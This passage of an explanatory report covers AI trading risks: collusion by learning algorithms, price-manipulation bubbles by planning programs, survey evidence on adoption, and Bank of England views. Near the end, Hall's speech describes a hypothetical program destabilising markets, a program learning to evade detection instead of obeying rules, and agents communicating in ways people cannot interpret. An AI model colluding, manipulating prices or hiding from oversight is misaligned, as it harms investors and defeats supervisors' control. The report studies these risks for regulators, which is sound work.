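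Anand and colleagues used two kinds of AI investor in the game. The first used Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action and usually chooses the one with the higher score. The second was a set of separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, each given the same description of the game. In one version of the game, the fund's return was certain once *θ* was known. In the other, *θ* was the probability that the fund would succeed. If it succeeded, it paid as much as a fund with a *θ* of 1 did in the first version. If it failed, it defaulted and those who had stayed got nothing. The average payoff was the same in both, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved the same way.

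| Strength of the fund (*θ*) | Q-learning, certain return | Q-learning, risk of default | Language model, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above | All redeem | Some redeem, some stay |
| 0.77 to about 0.85 | All stay | All redeem | All stay |

When there was a risk of default, the Q-learning investors abandoned a sound fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "lose-lose" outcome because every investor would have earned more on average by staying.

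The cause is the "hot stove" effect, which takes its name from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. After each round, a Q-learning investor updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff

Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five on average and nothing when there is a default, so the average payoff is 1.6. If the score for staying starts at 1.6, each default cuts it by a tenth, and five in a row bring it down to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the investor now redeems. It then gets no information about what staying would have paid, so the score stays low.

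Five defaults in a row have a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but each investor trained for 500,000 rounds, so such runs were likely to occur. The mistake also spreads from one investor to another. If all 29 others redeem, staying still pays 1.05 on average, but when an investor's score for staying is 1.05, a single default is enough to make redeeming look better.

Random experiments can correct the mistake, since an investor that occasionally stays by chance will discover that staying pays. Anand and colleagues made these experiments rarer over time because they considered training expensive, and by the end an investor chose at random in fewer than 1% of rounds. They acknowledge that constant experimentation would have kept the scores closer to the true averages. When they made default less severe, raising its payoff from zero to 0.75 without changing the average, the investors stopped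 leaving funds in which staying was clearly best, at least within the training period. When they allowed the fund to run out of cash during a rush to redeem, the investors left even stronger funds, up to a *θ* of about 0.95.

The language models calculated the averages correctly, so the risk of default hardly affected their choices. They disagreed when the right choice depended on what other investors would do. At a *θ* of 0.55, some predicted that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. Others treated each investor as equally likely to stay or redeem, or planned for the worst case, and redeemed. The models disagreed even though their instructions were identical and the researchers had set their randomness to the minimum, so a forecaster with a copy of the model still could not have predicted how many would redeem.

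The language models were more predictable when each received a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. All of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and their total redemptions came close to what theory predicts. Fewer models redeemed when the researchers described the same game without mentioning funds or investors. Anand and colleagues suspect that training to please human raters has made language models cautious about money.

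This is good evidence that a program's method of learning can cause a run that neither the fund's condition nor the other investors' behaviour justifies, but weak evidence of how often that would happen in practice. The Q-learning investors started with no knowledge of funds and had no human supervisor, whereas a real firm could test its program on sound funds before using it. The language-model results come from a single 2025 model. Anand and colleagues also did not mix the two kinds of investor. In a mixed market, unjustified redemptions by Q-learning investors could give the language models a good reason to redeem too, because at a *θ* of 0.6, once more than 20 investors redeem, any investor who still can should do the same.

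## Trading algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate prices

The programs in the ECB redemption experiment were designed only to increase their own payoffs, yet they learned to pull their money out of a sound fund, which left them worse off. In simulated markets, programs that learn in much the same way have learned to trade almost as a cartel would, at other investors' expense. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. In a later simulation, programs that could plan ahead pushed prices up and then sold to investors chasing the rise. Researchers have not yet shown that either behavior occurs on a real exchange.

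### One step of Q-learning

The Q-learning programs in the redemption experiment kept one score for each action. A trading program keeps a separate score for each action in each situation, and the score estimates the profit that the action will bring both now and later. Like the redemption programs, it makes fewer random choices as training goes on. After each trade it updates the score of the action it took:

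new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best next score)

Here α is the weight on the newest result, ρ is the value of a dollar earned next period compared with a dollar now, and the best next score is the highest score in the table for the situation the trade led to. The redemption experiment used a simpler rule without the best next score, because its rounds did not affect one another.

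Take α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. A program that earns $50 in every period then has a score of 50 / (1 − 0.95), or $1,000. Suppose that this is its score for placing a large order after an ordinary price. It places the order and makes $60, but the order pushes the price to an unusual level, where the best score in the table is only $900. The new score is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (60 + 0.95 × 900) = 999.15

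The score has fallen because the trade led to a less profitable situation, even though the trade itself made more than usual. Over thousands of trades, small changes like this can steer the program away from large orders, even if no one wrote a rule against them.

### A market in which restraint pays

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two self-learning trading programs in a simulated market. In each period, both programs see an asset's true value and place an order. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined order of the programs and the noise traders, but not who placed which orders.

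Suppose the asset usually trades at $40, both programs know that it is now worth $52, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. If we leave out the noise traders, the programs' profits depend on their orders as follows.

| Orders | Price | Profit of program A | Profit of program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | $48.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | $46.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
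| A buys 4,500, B buys 3,000 | $47.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Competing traders end up buying 4,000 shares each, because neither can then gain by changing its order alone. In a cartel, they would buy 3,000 each, but this is hard to maintain because A can make an extra $2,250 at B's expense by secretly buying more.

When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 75% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Nearly all of this money came from the investors who ignored the news.

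Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the example, the price is $4 below the asset's value under competition and $6 below under a cartel. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. Price accuracy and liquidity both improved as the number of programs rose from two to nine.

### Punishment without a plan

The programs had no access to each other's orders, but they did have access to the previous period's price and the asset's true value. If the price had moved much further than usual for that value, both programs placed large orders in the next period, which reduced both their profits. The response was about equally strong after moderate and very large price deviations, and absent after small ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and human cartels can use it too.

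To check that punishment kept the profits high, Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. When the researchers withheld the previous price from the programs, the extra profits disappeared, which is strong evidence that the punishment sustained them.

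The programs arrive at this behaviour in stages, without either working out what its rival is doing. Early in training, when both choose mostly at random, large orders get the better scores. As random choices become rarer, both programs settle on large orders and earn only competitive profits, so the scores for the situation that follows an unusual price are low. Large orders placed after an ordinary price lead into that situation, so their scores sink, as in the worked step above, and eventually drop below the scores for small orders, which have hardly changed since early in training. Both programs then switch to small orders and earn more, which raises the scores for small orders. After an unusual price, large orders still have the highest score, and this produces the punishment.

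The strategy works only if the price shows how aggressively the programs have traded, which requires little random trading and many investors who ignore the news. If there are few such investors, the market maker sets the price close to its best estimate of the asset's value. The programs must then keep their orders small compared with the random ones, or the market maker will infer their information. As a result, random orders dominate the price, and it no longer shows whether a program has traded aggressively.

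### Shared caution

In markets where prices carried too little information for punishment to work, the programs still earned more than competing traders would, because they had all learned to trade too cautiously. They learned this through the "hot stove" effect seen in the redemption experiment. If a program places a large buy order just as random buyers push the price above the asset's value, it loses heavily and stops placing such orders, although they are profitable on average. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing large orders and their score drifts back to its true level.

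When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively in a noisy market, its rival did not react, and the first program returned to small orders in the next period. They call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence". More random trading weakens punishment but worsens the learning mistake, so collusion was strongest in very calm and very noisy markets and weakest in between.

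The mistake should be easier to eliminate than the punishment strategy. It shrinks when the programs give very little weight to each new result, since one bad trade then matters less. In noisy markets, a program that gave new results less weight than its rival did took much of the rival's profit, so a firm would have good reason to build one. But if both firms did this, both would earn less. When Dou and colleagues let the programs set their own learning rates, they tended to settle on high rates, which give each new result more weight.

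### Market makers that stop cutting prices

Investors rely on competition between market makers to keep the gap between buying and selling prices small. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tested whether learning programs would compete this way. Two programs offered to sell one share to each of a million clients in turn, and each client could buy at the lower price or not buy. The share was equally likely to pay 4 or 0.

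The competitive price was 2.68, which was higher than the average payoff of 2 because clients were more likely to buy when the share was about to pay 4. In standard theory, two competing sellers are enough to bring the price down to this level. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the programs settled on an average price of 4.97, and the price was above 2.68 in every run.

The programs charged too much because they had not learned that undercutting is more profitable. Punishment cannot explain this result, because the programs had no information about past prices. If both charge 5.0, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cuts its price to 4.9 wins every sale and earns 0.59 on average. But on any one client it earns nothing if the client does not buy, 0.9 if the share pays 4, or 4.9 if the share pays nothing. These results vary so much that a program would need about 140 clients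 for the 0.29 gain to reach twice its standard error, even if it already knew exactly what a price of 5.0 earned on average. In the experiment, a program's random choices gave it only about 90 tries at each price, and its rival's price was changing too.

The trading programs cut prices at first, when the gain from undercutting is large. As prices fall, the gain shrinks and becomes harder to detect, while the programs experiment less and less. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, says they stop exploring too soon, which could leave investors paying more.

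Foucault told the Atlanta Fed conference that policymaking becomes harder when nobody can predict how algorithms will respond to a new rule. The minimum price step in the experiment is an example. A smaller step should encourage competition, because a program can undercut its rival while giving up less money. But it also creates more prices to try, so the program learns less about each one. Colliard and colleagues found that when the step became small enough, the second effect outweighed the first and prices became less competitive. A regulator that reduced the step to lower investors' costs could therefore raise them.

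The programs also soon raised their price when the share's payoff became more volatile after training, since they then lost more money to better-informed clients, but they left the price unchanged when the payoff became less volatile. Higher costs reduce the current price's score until another price scores higher, while lower costs only raise the current price's score, so the programs keep it.

### Programs that plan ahead

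The programs described so far only react to past results. A program with a planning component also predicts how its trades today will change the market later. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested such programs in a follow-up study. Knowledge at Wharton presented the study to a general audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

The new simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also has arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited capacity to do so. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) reports that the programs learned to trade aggressively together until they had created a bubble, and then close their positions together at a profit. They could also do this in reverse, by driving a price too low.

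Suppose good news raises a share's value from $40 to $42. Trading programs buy a million shares at an average of $41.50. Trend-chasing investors see the price rising and push it up to $46. The programs sell to them at an average of $44.50, and the price then falls back to $42. The programs make $3 million, compared with $500,000 if they had sold at $42. The investors who bought from them lose $2.5 million.

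This kind of coordination should be harder than trading cautiously. Once the price reaches $46, each program would do better to sell before the others, which could end the scheme early. Punishment is also weak, because if no large bubble forms, there is little to take away from a program that abandoned the scheme. The programs overcame both problems with a more complex version of the price-trigger strategy, again without communicating. They settled on destabilising behaviour when trend-chasing was strong.

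### From manipulation to fragility

Collusion through cautious trading does not cause a crash by itself, but it reduces liquidity, so a forced sale moves the price further. Planned manipulation threatens stability more directly because it creates the price swings itself, and Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that it should worry regulators more for this reason. The harm would be greater if the trend-chasing investors had borrowed. A fund with a leverage of five that bought at $45 would lose a third of its capital when the price returned to $42, and might have to sell other shares to repay its lenders. This point about borrowing is an inference from the arithmetic of leverage, not a result of the simulation. Jonathan Hall raised a related concern about learning algorithms while he was a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

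### Would it happen on a real exchange?

A serious objection to the price-trigger result is that the programs took so long to train. Dou and colleagues ran their simulations until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. A program that traded once a second during New York trading hours would need more than three years for 20 million periods and about 8,500 years for 50 billion. The simulated market stayed the same throughout training, but a real market would change many times in those years.

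A firm could train its program much faster in a simulator, but the program would be training against imitations of its rivals, whereas the programs that developed the punishment strategy learned against each other. The objection about training time applies less to the results on market makers, whose average price stopped falling after about 20,000 clients.

The simulated markets are also very small and simple. Dou and colleagues never used more than nine informed traders, all of whom knew the asset's exact value. The investors who supplied most of the profits followed a fixed rule however much they lost, whereas real investors might change their strategy or leave. High profits should also attract competitors. Colliard and colleagues found that adding market makers brought the programs' prices closer to the competitive level. They note that research on Canadian shares found the same pattern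 when high-frequency market makers entered, although in theory two competitors should already have been enough to make prices competitive. The Canadian finding fits their explanation but does not show that learning programs caused the pattern.

Other researchers have found less cause for concern. *Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) concludes that nothing intrinsic to machine learning leads to uncompetitive prices. It attributes such prices, when they do appear, to programs avoiding losses on assets of uncertain value rather than to collusion. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning For Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) also reports competition without collusion, in a simulation where market makers had different objectives. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on how researchers design the programs and the market.

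Goldstein thinks the findings are quite credible for real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but a program does not. This answers only part of the objection. The same program would probably behave the same way in an identical market, but no real market is identical to the simulated one. The 2025 paper claimed less, describing its experiments as qualitative and a proof of concept, and acknowledged that trading firms may not rely only on Q-learning.

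Researchers cannot yet tell from market data whether trading algorithms collude, because they do not know which traders use which algorithms. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from other industries. Dou and colleagues cite research that found pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices at German petrol stations. Petrol stations usually have only a few local rivals and display their prices openly, so colluding should be easier for them than for investors who hide their orders.

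### Collusion without an agreement

Cartel law generally targets agreements between competitors. According to Goldstein, regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent because they believed people could hardly sustain collusion without them. The programs in these simulations never communicated, and their developers intended only for them to make money.

Some critics think "collusion" is the wrong word. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) questions how traders can collude without an agreement or any intent to do wrong. Dou and colleagues define collusion by what traders do. Their profits must be higher than under competition, and each trader must be able to gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by departing from the group's behavior.

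Brown's objection is stronger against the programs that learned to be too cautious. Each made its own mistake without responding to the others, so it is hard to see what a court could order them to stop doing. The price-trigger programs are closer to a real cartel, because each one's restraint depends on the prospect of retaliation. Dou and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who discussed whether the law should define collusion as high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, even without an explicit agreement. That definition would cover the price-trigger programs but probably not the cautious ones, although other investors lose money in both cases.

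Existing law may be easier to apply if the firms bought their programs from the same supplier. Competition lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when a common supplier coordinates its customers. Dou and colleagues suggest that similar base models could also coordinate trading programs, even by accident. In their main experiments, the simulated programs all used the same algorithm, but the programs still colluded when given different learning rates.

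Manipulation cases raise a similar problem because they often depend on the trader's intent, as did the charges against Navinder Singh Sarao after the flash crash. The planning programs place genuine orders, buying after good news and selling later, as many honest investors do. Some countries' rules also cover trades that give misleading signals, whatever the trader's purpose, but a regulator would still have to show that the programs' trades were misleading and not just an early response to the news. The case would be easier to make against a firm that had noticed the pattern and kept the program running.

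Trading records alone may not be enough to prove collusion of this kind. Dou and colleagues identified the punishment strategy by making one program deviate from the collusive strategy and observing how the other responded. To repeat that test, a regulator would need working copies of rival firms' programs and a realistic market to run them in.

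## How widely machine learning is used in trading

The danger from similar models, forced selling and learned collusion depends on the share of trading that machine learning influences, which nobody has measured. Surveys suggest that specialised trading firms commonly use machine learning to make forecasts, but that few, if any, let it trade without human supervision. The most widely quoted figure, that machine learning drives 60–70% of share trading, probably comes from charts of all algorithmic trading, whether or not it uses machine learning.

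### Where the 60–70% figure comes from

In May 2026, Anand and colleagues wrote in an ECB research bulletin that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounted for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. They cited *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025). The closest match to this figure in that book is a pair of charts from a 2018 Goldman Sachs publication, which show algorithmic trading's market share by region and asset type.

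The charts cover 2004 to 2016 and include every kind of algorithm, from programs that sell 500 shares a minute by a fixed rule to neural networks. The book treats the growing use of AI in these programs as a separate, more recent development. It also notes that most research on the effects of algorithmic trading was done before trading programs used AI tools. If the 60–70% figure comes from these charts, it measures all algorithmic trading about a decade ago rather than the use of machine learning today.

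A newer IMF technical note, *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), reports that by December 2024 algorithms accounted for roughly 30% or more of the value of share trading in each region covered, with the highest share in the United States. These figures do not separate machine learning from algorithms that follow fixed rules either.

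The claim could still be roughly right by accident. In a 2023 survey by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) reported that 80% to 100% of their algorithms used machine learning. If algorithms place 65% of all orders, and the Dutch percentages apply to all those orders, machine learning influences 52% to 65% of all orders. But brokers carrying out clients' orders do much of the algorithmic trading, and they may use simpler programs. If proprietary trading firms place half of the algorithmic orders and use machine learning for 90% of them, while everyone else uses it for 20% of theirs, machine learning influences about 36% of all orders.

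The percentage also depends on what is counted, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If algorithms place 65% of orders and buyers and sellers meet at random, algorithms are on at least one side of 88% of trades and on both sides of 42%.

### What the surveys asked

Several other organisations have surveyed the use of AI in finance. Foucault and colleagues report results from Mercer, an investment consultancy, and BarclayHedge, a hedge fund data company. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives figures from its 2024 survey with the FCA. Lim and colleagues cite the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. In June 2026, Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported a finding by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

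| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AFM, 2023 | Dutch proprietary trading firms | 80–100% of their algorithms used machine learning |
| BarclayHedge, cited in 2025 | Hedge funds | More than 50% used machine learning to develop strategies |
| Mercer, 2024 | 150 people at asset management firms | 48% said their firm used machine learning, and 26% generative AI |
| CFA Institute, 2024 | Investment professionals | 35% used tools such as ChatGPT in their work |
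| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | UK financial firms of all kinds | 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in 2026 | Finance firms | 52% used agentic AI |

None of these surveys measured the share of trading that machine learning influences. A survey of firms counts a small fund and a giant market maker equally. If only 20 of 100 firms used machine learning, but they used it for all their trades and did 70% of the trading, the survey would report 20% rather than 70%. If all 100 firms used it for 1% of their trades, the survey would report 100%, even though machine learning influenced only 1% of trades.

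Mercer also asked asset managers what they use AI for. According to Lim and colleagues, 40% of respondents used it to analyse large data sets, 32% to generate ideas and 31% to find signals. Only 25% used it in investment decisions, though a person may still have made the final choice, and 29% did not use it in their investment process.

### Forecasting, execution, market making and research

The risks also depend on what the machine-learning model does. The most detailed account of this is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for professional markets. The FMSB based the review on discussions with its members, who have an interest in showing that their existing controls are adequate. The review explains how trading systems work but does not count firms or trades.

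Forecasting is the best-established use. The FMSB found that firms most often use AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to predict prices or measure liquidity, while conventional programs interact with the market. Market contacts told the Bank of England that hedge funds and proprietary trading firms use decision trees and neural networks, which they mostly build themselves. Building models in-house makes identical forecasting models less likely, though firms can still train them on the same data.

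The Bank's contacts had not found any technique that consistently beat the others, or even their older strategies, across a range of tasks. This is a useful check on the academic results, because a trading firm's older strategies may be much harder to beat than the three-signal regression Gu and colleagues used in their test.

Programs that execute trades split a large order into smaller ones to reduce its effect on the price. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares in a day. A machine-learning model forecasts that 20% of the day's trading will happen in the last half-hour, and a fixed rule schedules 200,000 shares for that time. The model affects when the fund trades, but not what it buys. Some banks go further and use reinforcement learning to decide how to carry out large orders. Foucault and colleagues give the example of Aiden, a program developed by the Royal Bank of Canada.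 Other programs use AI to choose which exchange to send an order to, though the FMSB points out that many firms did this before the recent advances in AI.

Market makers have used algorithms for years to set prices and adjust them quickly. The FMSB gives a hypothetical example of a currency dealer adding several kinds of AI to such a system. A language model turns news into a signal, other models forecast prices and demand from clients, and reinforcement learning adjusts the prices the dealer offers. Separate limits on price, order size and total holdings apply before any trade goes ahead.

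No survey shows how many market makers let a program learn its own pricing strategy. Even for the Dutch firms, Foucault and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithms only supplied forecasts to fixed trading rules or learned their own trading strategies. The simulations of collusion used programs that learned from their own trading profits, so the high Dutch figure is weak evidence of how many firms' programs could collude.

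Firms mostly use language models for research and office work. In a 2025 consultation report cited by Lim and colleagues, IOSCO found that financial firms used generative AI mainly for internal tasks, such as automating routine work, answering staff questions and managing risk. The FMSB also listed generating research reports, reviewing trade documents and turning clients' chat or phone requests into trade tickets, which record the details of a trade. It knew of no firm using generative AI directly in trading.

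A language model can influence trading even when it does not trade directly. In the FMSB's example, the dealer keeps the model away from the market because it is too slow, but its analysis of the news still feeds into the price forecasts. If many firms' language models misinterpret the same announcement, fixed-rule programs could all trade on the error. The ChatGPT headline strategy also combined a language model with a simple trading rule.

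### Traces in prices and patents

Market data offer indirect evidence that machines already trade on text. The Federal Reserve's meeting minutes are far too long and complicated for a person to read in 15 seconds. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) compares how American share prices move in the first 15 seconds after publication and over the first 15 minutes. Since 2017, the two movements seem to have been in the same direction more consistently.

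Machine reading is a plausible explanation for the faster reactions to the Fed's minutes, and investors told the IMF that AI could already be producing trading signals from them. But the Fed publishes minutes only eight times a year, so the comparison relies on few events. The IMF chose 2017 as the dividing year because it dates the introduction of large language models to then, but few traders can have been using them that early. Older programs that search for key phrases could also have sped up reactions.

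The Bank of England cites an IMF finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. Patents show what firms are working on, but a firm may never use an invention it patents, and it may keep its best trading methods secret rather than patent them.

### How far AI agents trade on their own

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). Her source was the FMSB review, so her statement and the review's count as one piece of evidence. According to the review, no market-facing AI operates with full autonomy, and people can still intervene in the trading systems that use it.

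The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that, based on its discussions with firms, autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be widely used, though some firms were experimenting with neural networks that could run a strategy with very little human involvement. Such a model has to decide what to buy, when, how much, and how to respond to other traders, while keeping within the firm's risk limits and the law. Learning to do this takes far more good data than learning to forecast a price, and many markets do not have enough. Firms also worried that a model might take large, unexplained positions in conditions unlike those in its training data.

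The Cambridge figure of 52% is consistent with this because it covers finance firms in general, and a bank that uses an agent to collect documents but not to trade could count as a user. "Some autonomous decision-making" in the Bank and FCA survey is similarly broad, because it could include a program that blocks suspicious card payments.

These findings may go out of date quickly. Breeden warned that firms' use of autonomous AI could change fast, and said that the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete had been doubling about every four months. Firms may adopt such AI much more slowly than the models improve, because they have to test it and satisfy their risk managers, but a 2024 survey is still a poor guide to what they are trying now.

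Surveys of firms also leave out people who trade for themselves. Anand and colleagues note that small investors increasingly ask language models for financial advice. If many of them follow similar advice, their trades could become more alike even though each person places their own orders.

### Funds that say AI manages them

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that advertise their use of AI give outsiders a rare view of AI trading. An ETF is an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and many ETFs publish their holdings every day. The IMF found that AI-run ETFs turned over their holdings much more often than other actively managed ETFs. Several traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF took as a sign that such funds might sell together under stress.

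This is weak evidence of herding, because turnover includes both purchases and sales. If one fund sells $10 million of airline shares and another buys them, both have high turnover, but together they have not pushed the price up or down. A better test would check whether the funds sold the same shares on the same days, and did so more often than other funds with similar holdings.

The "AI fund" label is also unreliable. A fund may advertise AI to attract customers even if the technology has little influence on its investments, and a hedge fund that relies on machine learning may not disclose it. Publicly advertised AI funds may therefore trade quite differently from the private funds that matter more for financial stability.

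### What supervisors cannot see

Exchange records show who placed an order, but not what produced the forecast behind it. If a neural network predicts that a share will fall, a manager approves the sale and a fixed-rule program carries it out, the sale looks the same in the trading data as one based on an analyst's report. The Bank of England similarly says that the effects of AI in general may not be apparent in market prices or the usual measures of firms' financial strength, because firms use it inside their own processes.

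Shared suppliers are also hard to trace. Two funds might buy news analysis from different companies without knowing that both companies rent the same language model. Asking the funds might not help, since about half of the firms in the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used.

Definitions of AI also differ. The FSB defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, which could arguably include an ordinary regression. The FMSB leaves ordinary regression out of its review and notes that some people do not regard even machine learning as AI. A fund that forecasts returns with a regression could therefore count as an AI user in one survey but not in another. Figures for algorithmic trading also depend on what is counted. Lim and colleagues' figures for India's two main stock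 exchanges include orders sent through direct market access, an electronic connection that human traders can also use.

In October 2025, the FSB published a report on monitoring AI adoption, with indicators authorities could track, including firms' dependence on outside suppliers. The Bank of England already combines its survey with market data, discussions with firms and figures on the market shares of common AI suppliers. It wants more replies from the kinds of firm under-represented in its survey, and may also start collecting reports of AI-related incidents.

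Even a complete count of the firms that trade with AI would not show how dangerous their trading is. A thousand funds with different models and no debt could be safer than ten heavily indebted funds that all depend on one model. Supervisors could tell these cases apart only by linking each firm's models and suppliers to its holdings and borrowing.

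## What central banks and supervisors have concluded

None of the authorities discussed here has concluded that machine-learning trading threatens the financial system today. Most think it could become a threat if many firms let similar programs make their own trading decisions, but they are unsure how likely that is. The Bank of England has explained its reasoning in the most detail. Its officials became more worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, mainly because of what AI agents did outside financial markets.

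Official documents differ in how much authority they carry. The reports of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) give the agreed position of its members, who include Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A speech may give only the speaker's opinion. Central banks also publish research by their own economists without endorsing its conclusions.

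### Hall's first risk: a brittle market

In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the FPC, gave a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), about programs that would use deep neural networks to choose and carry out whole trading strategies. He stressed that the views were his own and that he was describing possible future programs, not "anything I am seeing in the market today".

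His evidence for the second point was the Dutch regulator's survey. It found that most of the machine learning in trading firms' algorithms was linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. The algorithms relied on market data, such as recent price trends and the orders waiting on an exchange, not information about the underlying value of what they traded. Wide use of machine learning therefore did not mean that firms were already running the kind of program Hall feared.

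Hall called his first imaginary program Val. It would learn to estimate an asset's value from past prices and economic data, then buy when the price was below that value and sell when it was above. If Val earned more than human traders, investors would move their money to it and the humans would leave the business. Hall had seen programs displace human traders before. Early in his career he would prepare several trades ahead of an American employment report and rush to place the right one, but he thinks no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

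Val would make prices more accurate in normal times. Hall feared it would also leave the market less able to absorb a shock, partly because neural networks can make confident mistakes after a tiny change in their inputs. In 2014, researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. A small price change might similarly turn a program's "buy" into a "strong sell". The firm's staff would struggle to tell whether the program had made an error or found something important in the prices.

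He also expected firms to borrow more. As more money goes into one strategy, the pricing errors it exploits shrink, and funds need more leverage to earn the same return. For example, a fund that gains 2% a year on its assets and wants to earn 20% on its own capital must hold assets worth ten times that capital, ignoring the cost of borrowing. If competition reduces the gain to 1%, it must hold 20 times its capital. A 5% fall in the assets would then cost the fund all of its capital, rather than half.

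Hall compared this with the 1990s, when he became a trader. Funds and banks were hiring mathematicians to copy the success of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. The fund almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Its risk calculations had not used data from volatile periods such as 1987.

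The least certain part of the argument is that Val and its competitors would trade alike. Hall thinks human traders make markets resilient because each can take in only part of the available information, and they interpret it differently. Programs that can process nearly all of it might reach the same conclusion. He added in a later webinar that programs built on the same base models could become more correlated and cause flash crashes, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' summary, *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*.

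In the 2024 speech he called this his "intuition" and accepted that a market of programs might be as diverse as a market of people. He thought it quite possible that new models would increase diversity at first and reduce it later. If so, a regulator who found varied trading in the early years could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Hall's second risk: a program that profits from instability

The second imaginary program, Flo, would try to predict what other traders will do and mostly ignore what an asset is worth. Many human traders already work this way. If a share worth $40 trades at $36, a value trader buys it. A trader who expects a large fund to keep selling tomorrow will sell the share too, and plan to buy it back later for less.

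Hall worried that Flo might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then act to destabilise them. Suppose the share trades at $36 and a heavily indebted fund will have to sell if the price falls below $35. Flo borrows shares and sells them at an average of $35.50, which pushes the price below $35. The fund sells everything it has, the price drops to $32, and Flo buys back its shares at an average of $32.50, making $3 on each. Flo would not gain from doing this when no fund was close to being forced to sell, so a firm might monitor the program for months without ever seeing the behaviour.

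He also expected programs like Flo to collude, citing the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. He also drew on research showing that learning programs in groups can develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret, and can influence what each other learns. A firm might test its program thoroughly and still find that the program's goals changed after months of trading against other firms' programs.

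The argument about Flo has gained more support since 2024 than the argument about Val. In later simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, programs created bubbles and sold to trend-chasing investors, much as Hall described. The evidence still comes from artificial markets. A real program would need positions large enough to move the price, and it would lose money if other investors bought the cheap shares before the indebted fund had to sell.

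### Who answers for the program

Hall argued that a manager who uses a trading program is responsible for what it does, as she would be for what a human trader does. Firms often explain a neural network to their managers with a simplified description of which inputs matter most. Hall argued that this description is no defence if the program behaves differently from it. The manager chose a complicated model over a simple one because she expected the difference to make money, so she is responsible if the difference causes harm.

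He described a safer approach that he understood some firms already used, in which deep learning finds new trading signals and a conventional, more predictable program trades on them. Firms that go further would need strict loss limits, a way to switch the program off, and repeated tests. The tests must be repeated because a network that keeps learning from new data can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This could include its training in the rules.

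Hall was cautiously optimistic about teaching programs to obey market rules. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic had described a method of training a language model to judge its own answers against written principles, which it called a constitution. A trading firm might use the regulator's rule book in the same way. He warned, however, that the program might learn to avoid being caught rather than comply. In the webinar he called finance an interesting test for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because finance already has written rules, while ordinary human morals are much harder to specify.

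### The committee's position in 2025

The FPC published its own position in April 2025, in the *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI. The Bank of England named four areas of concern:

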